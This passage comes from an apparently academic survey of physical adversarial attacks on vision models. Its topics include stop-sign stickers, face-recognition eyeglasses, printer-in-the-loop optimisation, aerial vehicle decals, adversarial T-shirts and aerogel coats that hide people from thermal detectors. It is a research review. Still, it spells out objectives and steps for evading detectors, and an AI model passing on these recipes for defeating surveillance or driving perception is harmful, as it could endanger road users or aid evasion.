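They also found that adding a penalty on the L2 size of the patch hardly reduced the range of positions from which it worked, which fits less well with the trade-off. The patches covered 20% of the target object and had few other restrictions on their colours, so it may have been possible to reduce their L2 size without making them much less effective.

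### Viewpoints that the average hides

Averaging can also favour a perturbation that usually fails. If a third perturbation in the earlier example changed the score by +6, −1 and −1, its average would be +1.33 and EOT would rank it above B. The log-probability in the original objective limits this effect because it can't rise above zero, however confident the model is at one angle. Attacks on detectors often average a confidence score instead, so a total failure at one angle lowers the average by no more than a fixed amount.

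Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, compared three EOT attacks that cover cars with a pattern and found that they failed at similar camera angles. They trace this to the car's shape and to the parts that the pattern leaves uncovered. Ideally, the attacker would minimise the loss at the worst condition, where a high loss means that the detector still finds the car. Searching for the worst condition at every step would be too slow, so their program keeps a table with a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and draws the hard ones more often. This approximately minimises

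$$\tau \log \sum_{i} \exp\!\Big(\frac{L(a, c_i)}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $a$ is the surface colour, $c_i$ is a condition and $\tau$ controls how strongly the worst conditions dominate. The expression is a smooth upper bound on the largest loss. The match would be exact if the table held the current losses, but its running averages lag behind them.

They measured the effect with average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or draws false boxes. In simulation, the full method left six detectors with a mean AP of 0.068, compared with 0.097 when it sampled all conditions equally, and the score fell for all six.

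Optimising for all distances at once can also require conflicting changes to the texture, because fine detail shows only close up. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) attacked a robot arm that sees through a camera on its wrist, starting between 25 and 80 centimetres from the altered object. They optimised the texture for distant views first, then gradually shifted to near ones.

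### Better renderers

Many attacks simulate changes in viewpoint by warping a flat patch and pasting it onto a photograph. Yuan and Zhang compared this shortcut with photographs of printed patches in seven real scenes. At less than a metre and more than 45° off centre, the shortcut predicted a success rate of 59.85%, but the real rate was 0.19%. Their own 3D reconstruction predicted 0%. The reconstruction was less accurate at three metres or more, where it predicted 42.17% for nearly head-on views and the real rate was 24.70%. Over all views, it predicted 45.96% against a real 45.26%, closer than in most individual conditions because its errors partly cancelled out.

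A differentiable renderer computes how every pixel would respond to a small change in the scene, as well as the image itself. This lets an attacker optimise far more than a texture. Of the 24 attack papers in *RenderBender*, a survey by Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024), 15 alter textures, 7 shapes, 5 poses, 2 lighting and 1 the camera. For shapes, the survey describes a gradient that the chain rule splits into three factors:

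$$\nabla_v C = \frac{dC}{dI} \cdot \frac{dI}{dn} \cdot \frac{dn}{dv}$$

Moving the corner points $v$ of a 3D model changes the directions $n$ in which its faces point. This changes how much light the faces reflect, which changes the image $I$ and therefore the attacker's loss $C$. The attacker repeatedly moves the corner points slightly in the direction that lowers $C$.

Edges cause trouble for this method because a pixel's colour jumps when an edge moves across it, and the jump has no useful gradient. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the jump with a smooth S-shaped transition. Their renderer also models how a surface's reflection depends on the directions of the light and the camera. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026), a survey of computer graphics, lists the current tools. Nvdiffrast and PyTorch3D are fast and project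 surfaces straight onto the image, while Mitsuba 3 can follow light along its whole path, including the bounces that the linear map leaves out.

Realistic driving and robot simulators usually provide no gradients (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025, *UNDREAM*). *Tex3D* (2026) works around this by leaving the robot simulator MuJoCo unchanged and rendering only the target object a second time in Nvdiffrast, with the same pose, camera and light. It computes gradients through this second rendering and copies the updated texture back into MuJoCo.

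Lou and colleagues reconstruct an object from photographs instead of building the scene by hand. Their technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the object as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. Normally, each blob can change colour with the viewing direction, so an optimiser can give the same surface a different pattern from each viewpoint, which no printer could reproduce. Their version separates the surface's own colour from the light falling on it, so the program can also simulate new lighting. They tested printed patterns on a 1:24 scale toy car, with about 1,200 photographs per method. The table shows the average precision (AP) of the detector YOLOv3, where lower means a stronger attack.

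| Pattern on the toy car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gradient calibration (2025) | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| R-PGA (2026) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The second row shows the method from *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which optimises over distances and angles. It worked well in normal light but hardly at all in low light, as expected for a condition outside the sampled range. However, ACTIVE, which does not use a relightable reconstruction, was almost as steady as R-PGA, so a pattern can be robust without more accurate simulation of the light.

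### Measured cameras

In 2018, the simulated camera was little more than random noise and random changes of colour. Some later attacks fit the simulation to real equipment. Phan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a camera's built-in image processor, which provides no gradients, and differentiated the network instead. *TRAP* (2026) uses a similar method for colour, training a small network on a colour chart and a photograph of its printed copy. According to *ISPCloak* (2026), two other attacks, ProjAttacker and Camera-Agnostic Patch, include a differentiable simulation of the camera's processing in the optimisation. Camera models from outside attack research are more detailed. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) simulates blur from imperfect focus, darkening towards the corners, sensor noise and the camera's response to brightness, and calibrates the simulation against real photographs.

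More detailed simulation isn't always practical. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) models the streaks of light caused by scratches on a lens with a simple geometric formula instead of Mitsuba 3. Full simulation would be slow to repeat at every step, and it would require details of the lens, scratch and image processing, which are hard to obtain for a camera already in use. Ranges chosen by hand also remain common. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a patch study, samples rotations of up to 20° either way and brightness changes of up to 0.1, much like the 2018 settings for flat images. Its range of sizes is wider, from 25% to 125%.

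The printed patches in Yuan and Zhang's seven scenes worked in fewer than half of the real photographs, even though the optimisation used EOT and had full access to the classifier. These tests make it look optimistic to argue, as Liu and colleagues do, that differentiable rendering has largely solved the problem of robustness and that transfer to unknown models is now the main obstacle.

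## Printable colours, masks and gradients through a real printer

Expectation over Transformation optimizes a perturbation to work under conditions that change between photographs, such as angle and light. Physical attacks also face limits that stay the same from one photograph to the next. A printer can produce only certain colours, very fine detail is lost, and someone with stickers can alter a road sign but not the street behind it. Attackers handle these limits with penalties, masks and restricted palettes, or by running each candidate perturbation through an actual printer and camera.

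### Colours a printer can reproduce

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked networks that match a photograph of a face to one person on a fixed list. They tried dodging, where any wrong name counts as success, and impersonation, where only one chosen name does. When they could digitally edit every pixel of the face, all the attacks succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 levels per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. They therefore gave up on faint changes and put the whole perturbation on the front of eyeglass frames, which cover about 6.5% of the picture and can take any colour the printer can produce.

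To find out which colours those were, they printed a colour chart, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 distinct colours in the photograph to 30. If $P$ is this set of printable colours, the non-printability score (NPS) of a colour $\hat p$ is the product of its distances to all of them:

$$\text{NPS}(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

The score of a whole perturbation is the sum of its pixels' scores. Suppose there is only one colour channel and the printer can print only black (0) and white (1). Mid-grey then scores |0.5 − 0| × |0.5 − 1| = 0.25, while black scores 0 × 1 = 0. The product is zero if any factor is zero, so lowering the score pushes each pixel towards some printable colour without fixing which one.

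A product of many distances behaves oddly, however. A colour at a distance of 0.5 from each of 30 printable colours scores 0.5³⁰, or about one billionth, although it is as far from the nearest printable colour as mid-grey is in the example. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, gives a different formula under the same name, which uses only the nearest printable colour:

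$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{\hat p} \min_{p \in P} \lVert \hat p - p \rVert^2$$

Adding distant colours to the palette doesn't change this version. The two formulas give values of very different sizes, so a penalty weight that suits one is unlikely to suit the other.

The printer may also replace one printable colour with another. Sharif and colleagues recorded which colour came out for each colour they requested, then used this map in reverse to choose the colours in the file. If a requested colour value of 0.7 prints as 0.6, the file should contain 0.7 wherever the design calls for 0.6. The small colour network in *TRAP* serves a related purpose during optimisation.

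Such measurements may not hold with a different camera or lighting. According to *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), the appearance of a patch printed on standard paper depends strongly on the camera and the surroundings.

### Smooth patterns and the eyeglass tests

Sharif and colleagues also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras record poorly. Their penalty is the total variation of the perturbation $r$:

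$$\text{TV}(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

For a single row of pixels, total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, even though both contain two black and two white pixels. The penalty is therefore much larger for fine alternation than for a single clean edge. Smooth areas of colour also look more natural, which makes it easier for the wearer to deny that the glasses are an attack.

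The complete objective for impersonating person $t$ is

$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} L(x + r, t) + \kappa_1\,\text{TV}(r) + \kappa_2\,\text{NPS}(r)$$

where $L$ is the loss for the wrong name $t$, and the numbers $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weight of each penalty. $X$ is a set of photographs of the attacker in slightly different poses, so one pattern has to work on all of them. The program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees at every step, since glasses move on the face.

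Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair to print. They tested two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, and took 30 to 50 photographs for each attack. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold that an operator might set to reject doubtful matches.

| Wearer | People on the list | Dodging (%) | Impersonation (%) | Impersonation above the threshold (%) |
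|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 87.87 | 48.48 |
| B | 10 | 97.22 | 88.00 | 75.00 |
| C | 10 | 80.00 | 16.13 | 0 |
| A | 143 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 143 | 100 | 16.22 | 0 |
| C | 143 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Dodging worked for everyone, but impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target. Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network at all with the standard frames, and got the results in the table with larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. Of the ten people, only C wore glasses in the training photographs, so the network had probably learned to associate glasses with C.

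The conditions were easier than they would be with a street camera. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression, and the attacker had full access to both networks. Sharif and colleagues also report no results for printed frames made without the colour and smoothness penalties, so we can't tell how much either one helped.

That gap remains in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026). Woo and Lee still included both the smoothness and colour penalties in their objective. They tried several smoothness weights, but kept the colour weight fixed and left a joint test of the two for later.

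### Stickers on a stop sign

A driver sees a road sign from many more distances and angles than a door camera sees a face. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) for this case. The method looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

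The mask $M_x$ is a grid the size of the classifier's input, with ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by it removes every change outside the permitted area, so the attack does not rely on altering the background. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the remaining change small. The second term is the product form of the non-printability score, summed over the distinct colours in the perturbation. RP2 has no smoothness penalty.

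The third term measures how far the classifier $f_\theta$ is from giving the attacker's chosen label $y^*$, using a loss $J$ averaged over pictures $x_i$ of the sign. The function $T_i$ transforms the perturbation to match the sign's appearance in picture $i$. If the sign appears rotated and half as large, $T_i$ rotates and shrinks the stickers in the same way. The pictures include real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and copies that a program has cropped, brightened or distorted. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because they expected simulated changes to miss some physical effects.

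The position of the mask affects how well the attack works, so they chose it in two steps:

1. They let the perturbation cover the whole sign and measured its size with the L1 norm. Under L1, a given amount of change costs the same wherever it goes, so the optimisation concentrates it where it affects the classifier most.
2. They placed sticker shapes over those areas and optimised again inside the new mask, this time with the L2 norm.

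An attacker can choose shapes that resemble graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs. Finally, the attacker prints the result, cuts it out and sticks it on the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers. LISA-CNN recognises 17 American signs, and GTSRB-CNN uses a German collection in which they replaced the stop signs with American ones. In the lab, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60° off centre. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, drove straight towards the sign from about 75 metres at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label and classified the unaltered sign correctly under matching conditions.

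| Alteration | Classifier | Chosen label | Lab photographs (%) | Drive-by frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100 | 100 |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100 | 84.8 |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7 | – |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80 | 87.5 |
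| Poster of a right-turn sign, only the arrow altered | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3 | – |

With 15 positions, each photograph changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points. Some successes were narrow. With the black and white stickers at 1.5 metres and 45°, LISA-CNN gave Speed Limit 45 a confidence of 0.37 and Stop 0.31. Four of the five failures of the graffiti lettering were also at 1.5 metres, which suggests that a closer camera does not always help the attacker.

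The results answer Lu and colleagues' doubt about moving cameras, but only for classifiers. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture to the sign by hand, which a car's software would have to do itself. When they cropped less precisely, with most of the sign still in view, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. The attacker also had full access to both small networks, so the rates do not carry over to commercial cars.

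The method also works on objects other than signs. A single sticker made Inception v3 label a microwave as a phone in nine of ten photographs, and another made it label a coffee mug as a cash machine in ten of fourteen.

### Using the real printer in the loop

Penalties only roughly model a printer's output, and without a more accurate model, a patch can lose much of its effect when printed. The 2025 study *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* tested two standard patch attacks on five objects. In digital tests, the patches lowered the average confidence of two detectors from 0.97 to 0.66. After the researchers printed the same patches on an industrial machine costing about $35,000, the average was 0.90.

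An attacker who owns the printer and camera could use them at every step, but a printer provides no derivatives for a gradient attack to use. Xu and colleagues got around this with a straight-through estimator (STE), a technique that runs the real process forwards and pretends, when computing the gradient, that it changed nothing. If $d$ stands for printing, photographing and cropping, they write the model's output as

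$$f(d(x+\delta)) = f\big((x+\delta) + \text{sg}[\,d(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\,]\big)$$

where sg, for stop-gradient, marks a quantity that the program treats as a constant when it differentiates. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.60 in the file and 0.48 in the photograph. The model receives the true value, 0.48, but the program treats it as the file value minus a constant 0.12. Raising the file value by a small amount then appears to raise the photographed value by the same amount.

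In practice, the attack runs as follows:

1. Print the current version of the picture, photograph the sheet and crop the picture out.
2. Run the model on the photograph and compute the gradient for each of its pixels.
3. Move the corresponding pixels of the digital file one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them to the budget.
4. Print the new file and repeat.

The true derivative is not 1, but Xu and colleagues argue that this hardly matters. Brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it on paper and in the photograph, so the estimated gradient has the right sign, and FGSM and PGD use only the sign.

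This holds if each pixel in the file affects only its own copy in the photograph, but it can fail when the printer or lens blends neighbouring pixels. Suppose each photographed pixel takes 60% of its value from the matching pixel in the file and 40% from that pixel's neighbour, and the gradients for two neighbouring pixels of the photograph are +1 and −2. Raising the first pixel in the file changes the loss at a rate of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, but the estimator uses +1 and moves the pixel the wrong way. A crop misaligned by one pixel causes a similar error, and Xu and colleagues give imperfect cropping as one reason their attack remained weaker than a digital one.

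They tested it in their six-picture repeat of the 2016 phone experiment, making 113 printouts in all on an office laser printer. Before any attack, ResNet-50 classified five of the six pictures correctly, both as files and as photographs. The table shows how many of the six ResNet-50 classified correctly in photographs of the altered prints.

| L∞ budget | FGSM | FGSM with STE | PGD | PGD with STE |
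|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the model recognised none of the six printed pictures altered by PGD with the estimator, and three of those altered by ordinary PGD. The perturbations made with the estimator were more effective in print than in digital form, where the model still recognised three of the six pictures.

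The result shows that perturbations as faint as four levels can survive an office printer. The evidence for an advantage over ordinary PGD is much weaker, because it rests on three pictures. If each picture had been equally likely to favour either method, all three would have favoured the same one in a quarter of such experiments. The larger budgets show the same pattern, but with the same six pictures.

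The phone also photographed each sheet from nearly straight ahead, and software corrected the remaining perspective distortion. The attack therefore adapted to one printer, one camera and practically one viewpoint. Xu and colleagues left combining it with EOT to later work.

Xu and colleagues extended the method to patches in CARLA, a driving simulator whose renderer provides no gradients. They rendered the image with the simulator but computed gradients through a simple perspective warp instead of the identity function, so that each pixel of the patch lined up with its place in the scene. Over 20 scenes, a patch limited to changes of 8/255 lowered a detector's average precision from 43.29% to 4.22%. Without this gradient estimate, a patch with no limit on its colours lowered it only to 38.73%. They did not print any of these patches.

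Printing a sheet for every step is slow, so the 2025 end-to-end study used a projector instead. A computer could project each new version of the patch onto the object, photograph the result and update the patch again. The detector YOLOv3 found a toy-sized stop sign with a confidence of 1.00 when the patch was printed and 0 when it was projected. For a model car, the confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.16.

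Part of this advantage may come from the projector's light rather than from the feedback. Measured in L2 distance, images with projected patches differed from the unaltered scene about four times as much as images with printed patches did. The method also needs a stationary object and a place to set up a projector in view of it.

### Aerial decals with measured inks

To design decals that hide vehicles from aerial cameras, Shrestha and colleagues went back to modelling the printer, but replaced the general palette with their own measurements. Their scanned chart of 216 colours showed how much colour strength printing removes, and it also supplied the colours for the optimisation.

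They built the limits into the search instead of only penalising violations. At each step, the program replaces every colour with one from the allowed set. This replacement provides no useful gradient, so the program ignores it when computing gradients, much as Xu and colleagues ignored the printer.

A second restriction removes detail that the camera could not record. For a patch with $R$ coloured squares along a side of $s$ metres, in an image where each pixel covers $g$ metres of ground, the number of squares across one pixel is

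$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s} = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2.0} \approx 7.2$$

The program blurs the patch by an amount that depends on $\rho$ before pasting it into a scene, so the optimisation cannot rely on detail that the blur removes. Flying higher increases $g$ and therefore $\rho$. In simulated views from almost directly overhead, the success rate against one model fell from 69.1% between 19 and 30 metres to 3.6% between 50 and 63 metres.

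To isolate the effect of the inks, Shrestha and colleagues compared two decals with the same 17 recorded settings. One used colours from an evenly spaced grid, as similar attacks often do, and the other used colours from the scanned chart. They made each decal three times from different random starting points and tested it on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles. Most of the target models were segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. An attack succeeded if the model detected the vehicle in the unaltered view but not in the altered one.

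Any large decal, whatever its pattern, might hide part of a vehicle, so the tests also included a control, an ordinary cargo marking of the same size in the same place. Only success beyond the control's can be attributed to the optimised pattern. The figures are percentages, averaged over the three runs for the two decals.

| Target model | Grid colours | Measured inks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
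| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 65.5 | 77.5 | 17.3 |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 10.6 | 14.7 | 0.1 |
| CLIPSeg, asked to find "a car" (segmentation) | 55.3 | 43.4 | 32.6 |
| FCOS (detector) | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 6.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Real inks clearly raised the attack's success on three of the six fixed-label segmentation models, including the first two in the table. Grid colours did better on CLIPSeg, which takes a written description of what to look for, and on two of the four detectors. The highest figures warrant some caution because DeepLabv3-R101 found the vehicle in only 27% of the unaltered views, and the percentages cover only those views.

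On the detectors, the control matters more than the choice of inks, accounting for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success. Without a control, a result of 5.6% on FCOS would mostly reflect the effect of putting any large marking on a roof. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, random patches accounted for a smaller share of the effect, lowering the detector's confidence by 16 to 29%, compared with 54 to 86% for optimised patches.

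Why real inks sometimes help is unknown. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that a duller or smaller palette steers the optimisation away from patterns that would not survive anyway, and made 11 more decals to test this. Stronger colours made no difference on SegFormer-B0, and success showed no trend as the number of inks rose from 3 to 32. But three palettes with the same number of inks, the same lightness and similar colour strength had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Hue was the only important difference between them, so the particular colours seem to matter, though each palette had only one run.

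The mixed result also applies only to decals that already obeyed other restrictions. In a separate test with a smaller decal, imposing every restriction at once, including a resemblance to the cargo marking, cut success from 4.2% to 0.1%. Requiring a decal to work on all vehicles and views weakened it more than requiring it to be printable. On 24 overhead views, decals made for a single view erased 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal with unrestricted colours, and 26.2% under the printing restrictions. Decals made for all vehicles and views erased 6.5% with unrestricted colours and 3.0% under the printing restrictions.

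A failed attack does not necessarily mean that the model is robust. A decal optimised directly against a segmentation model with a Swin-T backbone succeeded 0.5% of the time, hardly more than the control, because the optimisation was poor. After the team changed the loss and the way the program chose between inks, success rose to 5.9%.

The printed test on model vehicles rests on 21 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, that correspond to altitudes within the simulated range. The upper limit of 13.3% on the true success rate follows from the formula for no successes in $n$ independent trials, at 95% confidence:

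$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 13.3\%$$

If the real success rate were the same as the simulated 12.1%, 21 independent trials would still produce no successes about 7% of the time. The test is even weaker because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. The decal did work once, in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need about a hundred usable pairs to settle the question.

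Full-size printed patches have worked better when filmed from the air. Woo and Lee report on patches about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars, filmed from about 40 metres up. The detector's average confidence that an object was present fell to between 20% and 34% of its value for the bare car. In two tests in direct sun, filmed from a drone at about 60 metres, it fell to 51% and 75%. These ratios include the effect of covering the roof with any object. The attacker had full access to the detector.

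## Patches, clothing and car surfaces that fool object detectors

The stickers on stop signs and the decals on car roofs each suit one kind of object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed patch that works in almost any scene. They look for the patch $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\big[\log P(y_t \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

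The operator $A$ rotates or rescales the patch according to $t$ and pastes it into the image $x$ at location $l$. The original EOT averages over views of one object. This objective also averages over unrelated images and positions within them, so the patch can't depend on what surrounds it. An attacker can therefore compute the patch without knowing the scene and share the file for others to print.

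VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put their adversarial patch on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests on 400 random pictures per patch size, a photograph of a real toaster was much less effective than the patch. A patch that works across images and positions has to cover far more of the picture than a perturbation made for one image and one position. On a phone app that they had not designed it for, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the frame.

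Brown and colleagues think the attack exploits the way classifiers learn. A training picture may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent than any real object. They expected a detector, which labels objects separately, to find a toaster where the patch is and still find a banana beside it.

### Why detectors still saw the stop signs

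The stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues altered had fooled small classifiers in most drive-by frames. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues considered the result too clear to need significance tests. The detectors missed small signs, whether altered or not.

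They attribute the difference largely to cropping. The signs were cropped by hand and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removed most of the effect of distance and some of the effect of angle, whereas a detector's own boxes are never exact. A box's accuracy is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that lies a third of its width too far to one side has an IoU of 0.5, because the shared area is two thirds of a box and the combined area is four thirds. Many tests still count such a box as correct, so the pattern has to work at many offsets within the box.

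An attack that hides an object also has to lower the score of every candidate box that fits the object reasonably well, because the detector still reports the object if even one of those scores stays high enough. YOLOv2, a later version of YOLO, divides the picture into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and predicts five boxes per cell, so an input of 416 by 416 pixels produces 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes.

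Lu and colleagues again limited their claim to existing attacks, and by 2018 two groups had fooled detectors. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) reports that one group used EOT to attack Faster R-CNN's detection of stop signs. The other group, led by Eykholt, covered the entire red area of a stop sign with a pattern computed for YOLOv2 and found that it also worked on Faster R-CNN.

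Unlike classifiers of cropped signs, detectors can also be attacked through pixels outside the object. Lu and colleagues point out that YOLO uses features from much of the picture to predict each box and its label, though they expected this context to help the detector. *DPatch* (2018) trained a patch at random positions in the picture to attack detectors, and *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) studied patches that do not overlap the objects they affect. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch that can sit anywhere in the image and make a detector miss everything else. Patches trained on YOLO reduced its average precision, averaged over all object types, from 65.70% to 0.02%. A patch's effect on a detector is therefore not always local, as Brown and colleagues had expected.

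### Patches that hide a person

Stop signs all have the same shape and colours, but people differ in build, clothing, pose and the direction they face. To make a patch that would hide anyone holding it from a detector, Thys and colleagues optimised it on many photographs of pedestrians instead of simulated views of one object. They ran YOLOv2 on each photograph, pasted the patch at a fixed place within every box that contained a person, and varied the patch's size, brightness, contrast, noise and rotation.

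YOLOv2 gives each box an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object at all, and a separate score for each class. The loss combines the highest objectness score in the picture with the printing penalties that Sharif and colleagues introduced:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{nps}} + \beta\,L_{\text{tv}} + \max_b\, p_{\text{obj}}(b)$$

Here $b$ runs over the boxes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes. Thys and colleagues also tried minimising the score for "person", and minimising the product of the two scores. The table shows recall, the share of people that the detector still found, on test photographs with the patch pasted in digitally.

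| Patch | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Minimises the "person" score | 77.58 |
| Minimises the product of both scores | 39.31 |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46 |

The first figure is 100% by construction, because the evaluation used the detector's output on the unaltered photographs as the correct answer. The best patch hid 74% of the people, while random noise of the same size hid about 13%, so most of the patch's effect comes from its pattern. Lowering the class score tended to change the label from "person" to another class instead of removing the box. One such patch resembled a teddy bear, which is one of YOLOv2's classes. A patch like this is less likely to work on a detector trained without that class.

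Thys and colleagues printed the patch about 40 centimetres wide and filmed people holding it. They report that it generally worked well if held in the right place, but they give no success rate. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

A drawback of using only the highest score in the loss is that the gradient comes from one box at a time. If two boxes around the same person score 0.90 and 0.89, the whole gradient comes from the first until its score falls below the second's. The 2026 attack on vehicles by Liu and colleagues collects all boxes that overlap the target sufficiently, whatever their labels, and combines their scores in a smooth maximum like the one R-PGA applies to viewing conditions. This splits the gradient almost evenly between boxes that score 0.90 and 0.89.

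### Clothes that bend with the body

A patch on cardboard stays flat, but a shirt wrinkles and stretches as its wearer moves. Rotation, scaling and perspective can't reproduce this, because they keep straight lines straight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added a model of the cloth, the thin plate spline. It gives the displacement of a point with coordinates $(\phi, \psi)$ as

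$$\Delta(\phi, \psi) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(r_i), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from the point to the $i$th of $n$ control points. The first three terms shift, stretch and tilt the whole pattern evenly, while the sum bends it around the control points. One such function gives the horizontal displacement and another the vertical.

To obtain realistic deformations, they measured them on a real shirt:

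1. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed a person moving in it.
2. In each video frame, a program located the corners of the squares, which served as control points.
3. The program corrected for perspective between two frames and matched each corner to its nearest neighbour in the other frame.
4. It solved a set of linear equations for the coefficients $a$ and $c$ that move the first set of corners onto the second.

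The optimisation applied these deformations to the pattern along with the usual EOT transformations. It minimised the highest score of any "person" box in YOLOv2, and for Faster R-CNN it pushed all boxes towards the label "background". Xu and colleagues found the non-printability score hard to weight and to optimise, so they replaced it with a fitted formula that predicts the printed colour from the requested one.

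"Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in a Physical World" describes a pattern that hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of frames when added digitally and in 57% when a person wore the printed shirt. The earlier patch by Thys and colleagues, which had worked on a rigid card, succeeded in only 18% when printed on a T-shirt. Good results on a rigid card are therefore weak evidence that the same pattern will work on cloth. A print on the chest also can't work when the camera sees the wearer from the side or from behind.

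### Clothing for thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record heat, so ink colours barely affect their images. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* hides people from detectors that use these cameras with squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, fixed inside an ordinary coat. The squares block body heat and appear black in the thermal image, while the coat looks normal to the eye. The attacker can't choose colours, so they optimise the position and orientation of 36 squares, each 6 centimetres wide, on the front, back and sides.

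The researchers made a 3D model of a person in the coat, viewed it from all directions, and placed it in front of real thermal backgrounds. A garment's thermal appearance changes with its surroundings, so they photographed clothing by day and by night, indoors and outdoors, and switched between the four textures at random during optimisation. They also varied the positions and brightness of the squares.

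For the physical test, eight volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. The attacker had full access to the target detector, YOLOv9. The figures are the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded, meaning that the detector found no matching person with a confidence of at least 0.7.

| Clothing | Simulated | Real, indoors | Real, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65 | 7.12 | 8.38 |
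| Squares in random places | 38.19 | 26.53 | 23.03 |
| Squares in optimised places | 86.38 | 80.11 | 76.85 |

The optimised coat lost only 6 to 10 percentage points between simulation and reality. Its lead over randomly placed squares was slightly larger in reality, about 54 points compared with 48, so the arrangement still had an effect in the manufactured coat. The rates are less certain than about 2,000 frames per garment would suggest, because the frames came from 100 videos of the same eight people, and consecutive frames of someone turning slowly are much alike. The rates also depend on the confidence threshold, since more people count as hidden when it is raised.

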